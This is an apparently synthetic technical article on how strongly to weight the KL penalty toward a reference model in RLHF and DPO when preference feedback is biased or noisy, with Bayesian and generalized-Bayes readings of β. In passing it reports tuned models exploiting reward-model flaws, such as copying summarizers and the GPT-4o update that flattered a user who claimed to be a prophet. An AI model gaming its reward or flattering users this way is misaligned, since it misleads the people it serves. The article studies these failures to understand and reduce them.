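# How strongly to regularize toward a reference model when feedback is misspecified

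## What does the KL penalty do, and what is misspecified feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the tuned model close to the model it started from. The weight on that penalty is the KL coefficient, β. Choosing β is hardest when the feedback is wrong.

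### From comparisons to a tuned model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) put together most of the method, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a pretrained model further trained on good example answers. For any prompt $x$, the reference model gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Labelers see two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.

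Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler comparing two responses with equal rewards picks each half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the labeler picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model, a neural network that outputs a single number, by maximizing the likelihood of the recorded choices. That likelihood depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)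 describes the Bradley–Terry model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process" that is useful because it yields a simple loss.

In the last step, developers train a policy π (the reinforcement-learning name for the model that produces responses) to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

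averaged over prompts. Natural logarithms give the divergence in units of nats.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty, whose strength is set by a single number, for three rather different purposes. It keeps the output varied, and it stops the policy from moving to text where the reward model is no longer valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the goal, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent.

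### The best policy in closed form

The maximization has an exact solution, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves it in a few lines. Put both terms of the objective under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives

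$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response gets the lowest score.

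| | Reference | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.6, 0.3e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.74, which sum to 2.15. The policy approaches the probabilities in the reference column as β grows, while the probability of response C approaches 1 as β shrinks toward zero.

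Two responses with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had under the reference model, and a response with zero probability under that model stays at zero whatever its reward. The penalty also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It controls how far the policy moves and penalizes all deviations uniformly (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

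The solution depends on the reward and the coefficient only through their ratio, $r/\beta$. If every reward in the example were doubled, to 0, 2 and 4, β = 1 would produce the column now under β = 0.5. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, which is one reason to standardize them. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples. Even then, training only approximates the optimum. Their runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they fixed a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during training until the policy reached it.

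Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward. Each response's reward is β times the log of the ratio between its optimal and reference probabilities, plus β times the log of $Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ is far too large to compute for real text, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

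$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The β = 1 column of the table agrees with the algebra, since log(0.343/0.1) − log(0.279/0.6) is 2, the reward gap between C and A. DPO removes the reinforcement learning step but keeps the coefficient β and the Bradley–Terry assumption, and any error in the comparisons carries over directly to the policy.

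### Noise that averages out and errors that stay

Labelers often disagree, and those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That alone doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the model assumes choices are random. Two independent labelers who each pick the better response 84% of the time will agree at about that rate, and the same reward gap of about 1.6 in every comparison would produce it. This randomness is sampling noise, and its effect on the fitted reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

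Feedback is misspecified when its assumed link to what people want is wrong in a way that more data of the same kind does not fix. Suppose labelers compare a short answer and a long one of equal worth, and choose the long one 70% of the time because they take length as a sign of effort. The standard error on that share is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 comparisons and under half a point after 10,000, but the estimate settles near 70% when equal worth implies 50%. The fitted reward therefore gives the long answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 where the right lead is zero. Tuning with KL weight β then multiplies the long answer's odds relative to the short one by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1.

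### Kinds of misspecification

The assumed noise scale can be wrong. Researchers often add a reliability coefficient κ to the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the preference probability $\sigma(\kappa\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)])$. The standard model fixes κ at 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), comparisons cannot identify κ without some known reward to calibrate against, because careless raters judging large differences produce the same data as careful raters judging small ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) works through the arithmetic for simulated raters, where doubling the noise halves every effective reward gap, so a pair that raters label correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. A developer who fits rewards to the noisier labels gets rewards half as large, and β = 1 then acts as β = 2 did before.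 Overestimating κ seems to be the worse error, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's reliability was particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

Judgments can also be dependent. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Because these comparisons were "very correlated", the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them into one data set as separate observations. Keeping each labeler's ranking together and averaging its comparisons solved the problem. Dependence doesn't necessarily bias the reward. Copying every comparison ten times leaves the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward unchanged, but makes the likelihood as sharp as if there were ten times the evidence. Collecting more rankings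 doesn't correct this overcounting if their comparisons are still treated as independent.

Systematic rater bias does point the reward in a wrong direction. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave them no instruction to penalize copying, and some labelers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The tuned summarizers became what the researchers called "smart copiers". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and unwarranted confidence among the things labelers may reward. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), discusses flattery. It cites the April 2025 update after which GPT-4o endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior by giving too much weight to being supportive.

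Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) created this failure deliberately in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They turned questions that trip people up into pairs of one correct answer and one typical mistake, and labeled the mistake as preferred three times out of four. A Bradley–Terry fit to such labels scores the mistake log 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than the correct answer, however many labels there are. Their remedy lowers κ for individual comparisons that a language model judges likely to reflect a bias, and the models they tuned this way chose the unbiased answer more often. But the remedy relied on outside information, since they calibrated the judge on 20 annotated examples per bias and used known correct answers to set how much to lower κ.

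Pooling raters who want different things also causes errors, even if every rater is careful. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, although no rater is indifferent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a worse case with four responses and cyclic preferences. Comparisons between two sets of these responses favor one set on average, but the fitted reward has a lower mean for that set.

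Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not help to separate the types of annotator in such a pool. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types, and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. How much this matters depends on who the annotators are. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their labelers, accuracy fell only from 72.4% on those labelers to 69.6% on the rest. But their labelers were about 40 contractors selected with a screening test, and members of the wider public could differ from one another much more.

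Finally, developers may use a reward model on text unlike its training data. Labelers typically compare responses from the reference model, but tuning changes what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues explain that even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons it was fitted to, optimization will still concentrate on responses that it greatly overrates. Ziegler and colleagues tried to counter this by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest output and refitting the reward model throughout training. On one summarization task, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. The method made no difference on the simpler style tasks. New comparisons can therefore correct this error, but only if they cover the policy's current responses rather than the reference model's.

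### Taste, tuning or inference

According to Lambert, a KL penalty toward a reference model was still the most popular regularizer in RLHF in 2026, although Dymetman notes that some researchers drop it when a program can check the answers. Those who keep it must choose its strength, β. One view is that this choice is a matter of taste, because even with a flawless reward, someone has to decide how much variety to give up for a higher score. Dymetman calls β opaque and, for rewards of 0 or 1, replaces it with a target share of correct answers, which is easier to interpret but which someone still has to choose. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and the target is 80%, the odds must rise sixteenfold, so $e^{1/\beta} = 16$ and β ≈ 0.36.

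In practice, developers tune the KL coefficient, β. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values and found the best were near 0.01 to 0.02, with both 0 and 2 performing poorly. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that the OpenAI team generally chose the coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" to land in a range of KL divergence they thought reasonable, and mostly used 0.02. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still picked β from short grids, and the best value was 1 for one direction of the KL divergence and 0.001 for the other.

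Choosing the KL coefficient β by a sweep requires a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's faults, and such a measure is hard to find when feedback is misspecified. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the best β depended on the reward model. Performance fell sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. The best β also depended on the test. At the lowest β, scores were highest on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but dropped on grade-school mathematics. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so on AlpacaEval 2 the policy was scored by much the same judge it had been trained to satisfy.

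The remaining possibility is that β, or part of it, can be inferred. If comparisons are evidence about what people want, how far they move the reference model should depend on how reliable they are, and the data sometimes contain evidence of that reliability. The closed-form optimum suggests this approach because it has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior. Korbak and colleagues, who argued for this interpretation, conceded that it so far offered "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

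## In what sense is KL-regularized tuning a Bayesian update?

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the probability of some observation and rescales the product to sum to one. At its optimum, KL-regularized tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. This is a Bayesian update, rather than just the same algebra, only if $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability of some event.

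### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues supply an event. They introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, for "optimal", and define its probability given a response $y$ as $p(O=1|y) = e^{r(y)}$. Rewards must be zero or below, since no probability exceeds 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y|O=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{p(O=1)},$$

which is the optimal policy at β = 1. In their example the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the tuned model is the reference model conditioned on inoffensiveness. Someone could sample from the same distribution without any training, by drawing texts from the reference model and discarding each one with the probability that it is offensive.

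If a reward has an upper bound, subtracting that bound from every reward leaves the tuned policy unchanged and makes $e^r$ at most 1, so it can serve as a probability. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting 2 changes the rewards to −2, −1 and 0, so $e^r$ is 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A filter that keeps each draw from the reference model with probability $e^r$ keeps about 29% of draws, of which 28% are A, 38% are B and 34% are C. These shares are the tuned policy's probabilities at β = 1. If each draw has to pass the filter twice, independently, the shares become 7%, 27% and 66%, which are the policy's probabilities at β = 0.5.

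When 1/β is a whole number, tuning treats the reward as that many independent passes of the same test. At β = 0.02, a value OpenAI researchers have used, the reward counts as fifty passes, even though nothing was judged fifty times. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, describes the extreme case in which there is no penalty, so the update is infinite and the observation counts as absolute truth. A commenter on the essay compared the weak penalties common in practice to updating on a pretend data set with fifty copies of each example.

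Developers don't compute this posterior directly. They search for it, and the quantity they maximize is a bound. For any policy π,

$$\log p(O=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the tuning objective at β = 1, and it falls short of the left-hand side by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. In the example, the bound is log 0.29 ≈ −1.23. The reference model scores −1.5, and the optimal policy reaches the bound. Statisticians call maximizing this kind of objective variational inference. Korbak and colleagues think its main benefit is to separate the question of which distribution developers want from the question of how well an algorithm approximates it. A model can disappoint because the target distribution is bad or because the algorithm approximates a good target poorly.

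Hubinger and colleagues doubt that real training gets close to the target. Tuned models often show mode collapse, where they concentrate on one kind of successful answer at the expense of others that are equally good. The exact posterior would keep all of these answers in their original proportions.

The derivation also does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues set it to 1 and remark that any other value can be absorbed into the reward, which fits their concession about hyperparameters. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not explain why expected reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Anthropic researchers had found. The closed form does give this relation in one simple case. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with variance $v$, the optimal policy raises the mean reward by $v/\beta$ at a KL divergence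 of $v/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the gain is $\sqrt{2v\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$. But this relation holds at every β, so it gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

### Is the penalty only an aid to optimization?

When Korbak and colleagues presented their argument online, some AI safety researchers replied that the argument gave the KL term too much significance. These critics said a policy should usually end up putting all its probability on the output that looks best, because the best answer to a question is not random. They said developers who want ten different drafts should reward difference directly. In their view, the penalty is meant to keep the policy exploring and to slow its change enough for the reward model to keep up, and other ways of limiting the change might work as well.

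Some training runs omit the KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run with β = 0 that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on tasks whose answers a program could check. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, and the lecture describes the curves as healthy. This supports the objection where the reward is reliable, but it is weaker evidence where a reward model estimates what people want. Defenders of the Bayesian view focused on the second case in their reply. They doubted that feedback on complex tasks would ever be good enough to maximize outright, and argued that anyone who distrusts the reward model should keep a prior.

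McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, show that someone who ranks randomized decisions by expected loss alone has no need to randomize, since some single option always does at least as well. So the critics are right that expected reward by itself never justifies a spread-out policy. Doubt about the reward or a preference for variety can justify one, but there is no reason to expect both to lead to the same β.

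### Where 1/β and the learning rate coincide

Statisticians reached the same formula from another direction. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) is written for analysts who can state a loss but don't have a probability model for their data. Its update balances expected loss against KL divergence from the prior. In McAlinn and Takanashi's notation, the analyst picks the distribution $q$ over parameters θ that minimizes

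$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[\ell(\theta)] + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q(\theta) \propto \text{prior}(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(\theta)}.$$

This is the Gibbs posterior, and η is its learning rate, the power on the exponentiated negative loss. Replacing parameters with responses, the prior with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the loss with −r turns the expression into the tuning objective with its sign reversed and β in place of 1/η. The power is therefore 1/β, and the temperature, its inverse, is β. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, makes the same identification and calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood.

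The statistical theory gives a reason to use KL divergence in particular. Suppose a task splits into two unrelated parts, each with its own reward, and the reference model treats the parts as independent. A sensible penalty should keep them independent after tuning. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence does this for every such task. Multiplying KL by any positive constant preserves the property, so the argument doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be.

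McAlinn and Takanashi also distinguish two things called a posterior. A belief posterior is what someone should believe after an observation. A decision posterior is a randomized choice that trades off a loss against departure from a default. The Gibbs formula yields a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. In ordinary Bayes, the probability model then fixes the power on the likelihood at one. For a decision posterior, they write, η is "not pinned down by probabilistic semantics" and is part of how the decision is specified.

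The variable $O$ passes the formal test, but this does not settle β, because $e^{r}$ and $1-e^{r}$ are valid probabilities for yes and no, and so are $e^{2r}$ and $1-e^{2r}$. Choosing between these pairs requires a real event whose probability someone knows. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building the reward from such an event by asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the log of their answer. At β = 1, tuning then conditions on that property, to the extent that people's estimates are right.

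The lack of a real event also rules out a standard Bayesian way to choose a hyperparameter, which is to compare the marginal likelihood of each setting. This is the probability the setting gives to the data, averaged over the prior. McAlinn and Takanashi show that it is arbitrary for a decision posterior, because adding a constant to the loss rescales it without changing the posterior. In tuning, the counterpart is the normalizing sum $Z$. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, $Z$ grows without limit as β falls toward zero, so maximizing $Z$ pushes β toward no penalty. Subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0, which express the same preferences, but $Z$ now stays below 1 and approaches it as β grows. Maximizing $Z$ then pushes β toward a penalty so large that the model never leaves the reference.

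### A rater with a very large menu

In one setting, the event actually occurs and β = 1 is exact. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study image generators that developers retrain on pictures chosen by users, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Midjourney, for instance, offers four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge.

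In their model a user sees $K$ independent samples and picks each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to many. If the samples come from the reference model, the user's pick has the distribution

$$p_K(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the other $K-1$ samples. As the menu grows, the average of the terms in the denominator settles at the mean of $e^{r}$ under the reference model. The fraction therefore tends to $e^{r(y)}/\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]$, and $p_K$ tends to the optimal policy at β = 1. The evidence here is that a user picked this response from the menu. The power is one because the user chose once.

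Smaller menus have less effect, since a menu of $K$ responses can never make any response $K$ times as likely. In the three-response example, C starts at 10%. It rises to 16% with a menu of two and 22% with a menu of four, and approaches 34% as the menu grows. No value of β exactly reproduces the distribution for a menu of two or four.

The limit also depends on how consistently users choose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) repeats the calculation with a parameter for how sharply users discriminate, which plays the role of the reliability coefficient κ, and the limit becomes $e^{\kappa r}$. In this setting, the power κ is therefore a property of the users that one could in principle measure.

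However, an exact power does not protect against biased choices. Labelers who favor long answers in pairs would also favor them on a very large menu, and tuning at β = 1 would reproduce their choices, including the bias. Statisticians have separate reasons for using a power other than one when the model behind a likelihood is wrong, and the menu argument does not cover them.

### Resetting the reference model

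In Ferbach and colleagues' setting, the retrained generator produces the next menu. A second round of picks therefore multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r}$ again, and $k$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $e^{kr}$, which gives the optimal policy for β = 1/k.

The same algebra applies to tuning at any β. Suppose developers tune to the optimum, adopt the result as the new reference model and tune again with the same reward. Each round contributes another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$:

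$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\underbrace{e^{r(y)/\beta}\cdots e^{r(y)/\beta}}_{k\ \text{rounds}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)},$$

up to normalization. So $k$ rounds at β, with a reset after each, equal one round at β/k. Ten rounds at 0.1 end where a single round at 0.01 would.

A log that records only the divergence from the latest reference model does not show how far the policy has moved from the original model. In the three-response example, the first round at β = 1 moves the policy 0.30 nats, and the second moves it another 0.24 nats from its new starting point. The policy is then 1.06 nats from the original model, about twice the sum of the two steps. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the rounds continue, the variance of the reward vanishes and the generator produces only top-scoring outputs. In their experiments, which included the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the procedure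 amplified the biases of the reward.

Developers often refit the reward model between rounds. Tuning on rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ in turn, each at β, produces the same policy as tuning once on their average at β/k. Errors that vary from one refit to the next partly cancel in that average. Averaging does not reduce an error that recurs in every refit, such as a preference for length, and the effective KL coefficient is still smaller by a factor of $k$.

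### Responses and reward parameters

Most statistical work on the power concerns a different object from the tuned policy. Someone who fits a reward model to $n$ comparisons can describe their uncertainty with a posterior over its parameters:

$$p_\eta(\theta\,|\,\text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(y_{l,i})\big)^{\eta},$$

where $y_{w,i}$ is the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_{l,i}$ the rejected one. This is a power posterior, and η discounts or inflates the evidence in the comparisons. It's easy to confuse with the tuned policy, because both multiply a prior by an exponential and both contain an adjustable power.

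| | Distribution over responses | Distribution over reward parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | the reference model | a prior on the parameters |
| Evidence | one fixed reward function | n recorded comparisons |
| Power | 1/β | η |
| With more comparisons | the power stays the same | the distribution narrows |
| Limit | the highest-scoring response | the pseudo-true parameter |

When no parameter predicts the data correctly, the pseudo-true parameter is the one whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. For the labelers who prefer length, it is a reward gap of 0.85 between the long answer and the short one. With a flat prior and η = 1, the posterior for that gap has a standard deviation of about 0.22 after 100 comparisons and 0.022 after 10,000. Setting η to 0.5 increases these to 0.31 and 0.031 without moving the posterior's center.

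By contrast, once the estimated gap is 0.85, tuning the policy at a given β shifts the odds of the long answer by the same factor whether the estimate rests on a hundred comparisons or a million, because $e^{r/\beta}$ does not include the sample size. There is also no true response for the policy to converge on as data accumulate. The policy does concentrate as β falls, but on whichever response the reward model scores highest, and if the reward model is faulty, that may be the response it overrates most.

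Guarantees about one distribution therefore don't carry over to the other. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recognizes this in a neighboring field, the search for changed inputs that would have altered a model's decision. It places a Gibbs posterior on those inputs, notes that the known generalization guarantees are for estimating a parameter, and claims no analogous guarantee for its own posterior.

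The learning rate η affects the policy indirectly, through the posterior mean of the reward. The tuning objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who is uncertain about the reward and maximizes the expected objective needs only that mean. With a prior centered on equal rewards, a smaller η pulls the posterior mean reward differences toward zero. When there are only two responses, this is exactly equivalent to a larger β. With many responses, it shrinks poorly measured differences more than well measured ones, which no single β can do. The effect of η also fades as comparisons accumulate, while the effect of β does not.

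### Why DPO's β is not a power on the likelihood

DPO seems to merge the two distributions. It fits the policy to comparisons by maximum likelihood, and β appears inside that likelihood, so one might take it for η. A single pair of responses shows the difference. Let Δ be the amount by which tuning raises the log-odds of the first response against the second, relative to the reference model. If raters prefer the first response 75% of the time, the average loss is

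$$-0.75\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.25\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

It is smallest where σ(βΔ) = 0.75, that is, at Δ = log(3)/β.

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies this expression by η and does not move its minimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, proves that rescaling the full objective by a positive constant likewise does not change which policy minimizes it. The power would matter only if developers added a separate prior on the policy's parameters or wanted a distribution over policies. The coefficient β, by contrast, is inside σ, so it changes how far the policy must move to express a given preference.

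The choice of β can greatly change how far tuning moves the model from the reference. If the model can give every response any probability, a 75% preference for one response over another multiplies their relative odds by $3^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 3 at β = 1, 9 at β = 0.5, and $3^{10}$, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. So if the reference model made the rejected response a thousand times likelier than the preferred one, tuning at β = 0.1 would make the preferred one about 59 times likelier than the rejected one.

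These are ordinary settings. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts, and Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range. Real models move less than the formula implies, because they use one set of weights for every prompt and training stops early. But sparse labels have the opposite effect. If each pair has a single label, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss of an unrestricted model keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the value of β.

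The comparisons also don't determine which β is best. With an unrestricted model, Δ can be set for any β so that σ(βΔ) matches the observed preference, so the lowest achievable loss doesn't depend on β. Kruzhilov ran into this problem in practice when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the UltraFeedback preference data. One run used β = 0.01 and another β = 0.02 with half the step size. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed about threefold and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points.

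In DPO, a smaller β doesn't guarantee a larger change. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so lowering β also shrinks each training step. Using plain gradient descent on another data set, HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov measured a final divergence of 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, as the closed form would suggest. At still smaller values of β, the model barely moved from its starting point. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, largely cancel this effect in the standard range. The main lesson is that a training run that never reached the closed-form optimum doesn't show where that optimum is.

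### The unit of reward

All of these numbers assume a unit for the reward. Suppose raters prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma\big((r_w - r_l)/s\big)$, where $s$ is the scale of their noise, the inverse of κ. At the optimal policy the reward gap is βΔ. Substituting it gives a preference probability of

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{s}\,\Delta\right).$$

Kruzhilov concludes that the coefficient in the DPO loss is the KL weight divided by the annotator noise scale $s$, and that comparisons can't separate the two until someone fixes the unit of reward. A coefficient of 0.1 might be a KL weight of 0.1 with $s = 1$ or a KL weight of 0.5 with $s = 5$. Both give the same loss and the same policy.

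The usual convention sets $s$ = 1, so a reward gap of one means that raters' log-odds of preferring the better response are one. Tuning then shifts the policy's log-odds between two responses by the raters' log-odds divided by β. At β = 1, this multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds, and at β = 0.1, by the tenth power of the raters' odds.

Other pipelines use other units. Ziegler and colleagues rescale the reward so that one unit is one standard deviation across the reference model's samples. If that standard deviation is 2 in log-odds units, a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 with the rescaled reward has the same effect as β = 0.2 with the original. If the reference model's answers were more uniform, the standard deviation would be smaller, and β = 0.1 would move the policy further for the same preference. Whether β = 1 is the proper Bayesian value therefore depends on the unit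 of reward.

Comparisons contain some information about noise. If two groups of raters judge the same pairs by the same underlying rewards, and one group's log-odds are consistently half the other's, its noise scale is twice as large. This ratio doesn't depend on the unit of reward. A developer can use it to decide how much to discount the noisier group relative to the other, but still needs another way to set the KL weight for the more reliable group.

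## Why raise a likelihood to a power when the model is wrong?

Bayes' rule assumes that some setting of the model's parameters generated the data. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that this assumption almost never holds exactly, and collecting more data generally doesn't fix the problem. The posterior can have the wrong location, the wrong width, or both. Raising the likelihood to a power mainly changes the width. Statisticians have offered several reasons for doing this, which don't all lead to the same power.

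### A posterior with the wrong width

With enough data, and under standard conditions, a posterior is approximately normal and centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that fits the data best. If the model is correct, the posterior's width matches how much that estimate would vary across data sets. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior, then also has 95% coverage, meaning that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated data sets.

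Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is still approximately normal when the model is wrong, but that its intervals lose this guarantee. The center now approaches the pseudo-true parameter, and the width follows from the wrong model's own assumptions. Two matrices describe the mismatch. Let $V$ be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood per observation, and let $D$ be the covariance of the score, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood for a single observation. Both are evaluated at the pseudo-true parameter. For $n$ independent observations,

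$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}, \qquad \text{real covariance of the estimate} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}DV^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance, because $D$ lies between two copies of $V^{-1}$. When the model is correct, $V = D$ and the two expressions agree. When it is wrong, the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution (*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, 2023). Raising the likelihood to the power η changes the posterior covariance to $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$, so with a single parameter, setting η = V/D makes it equal to the sandwich covariance.

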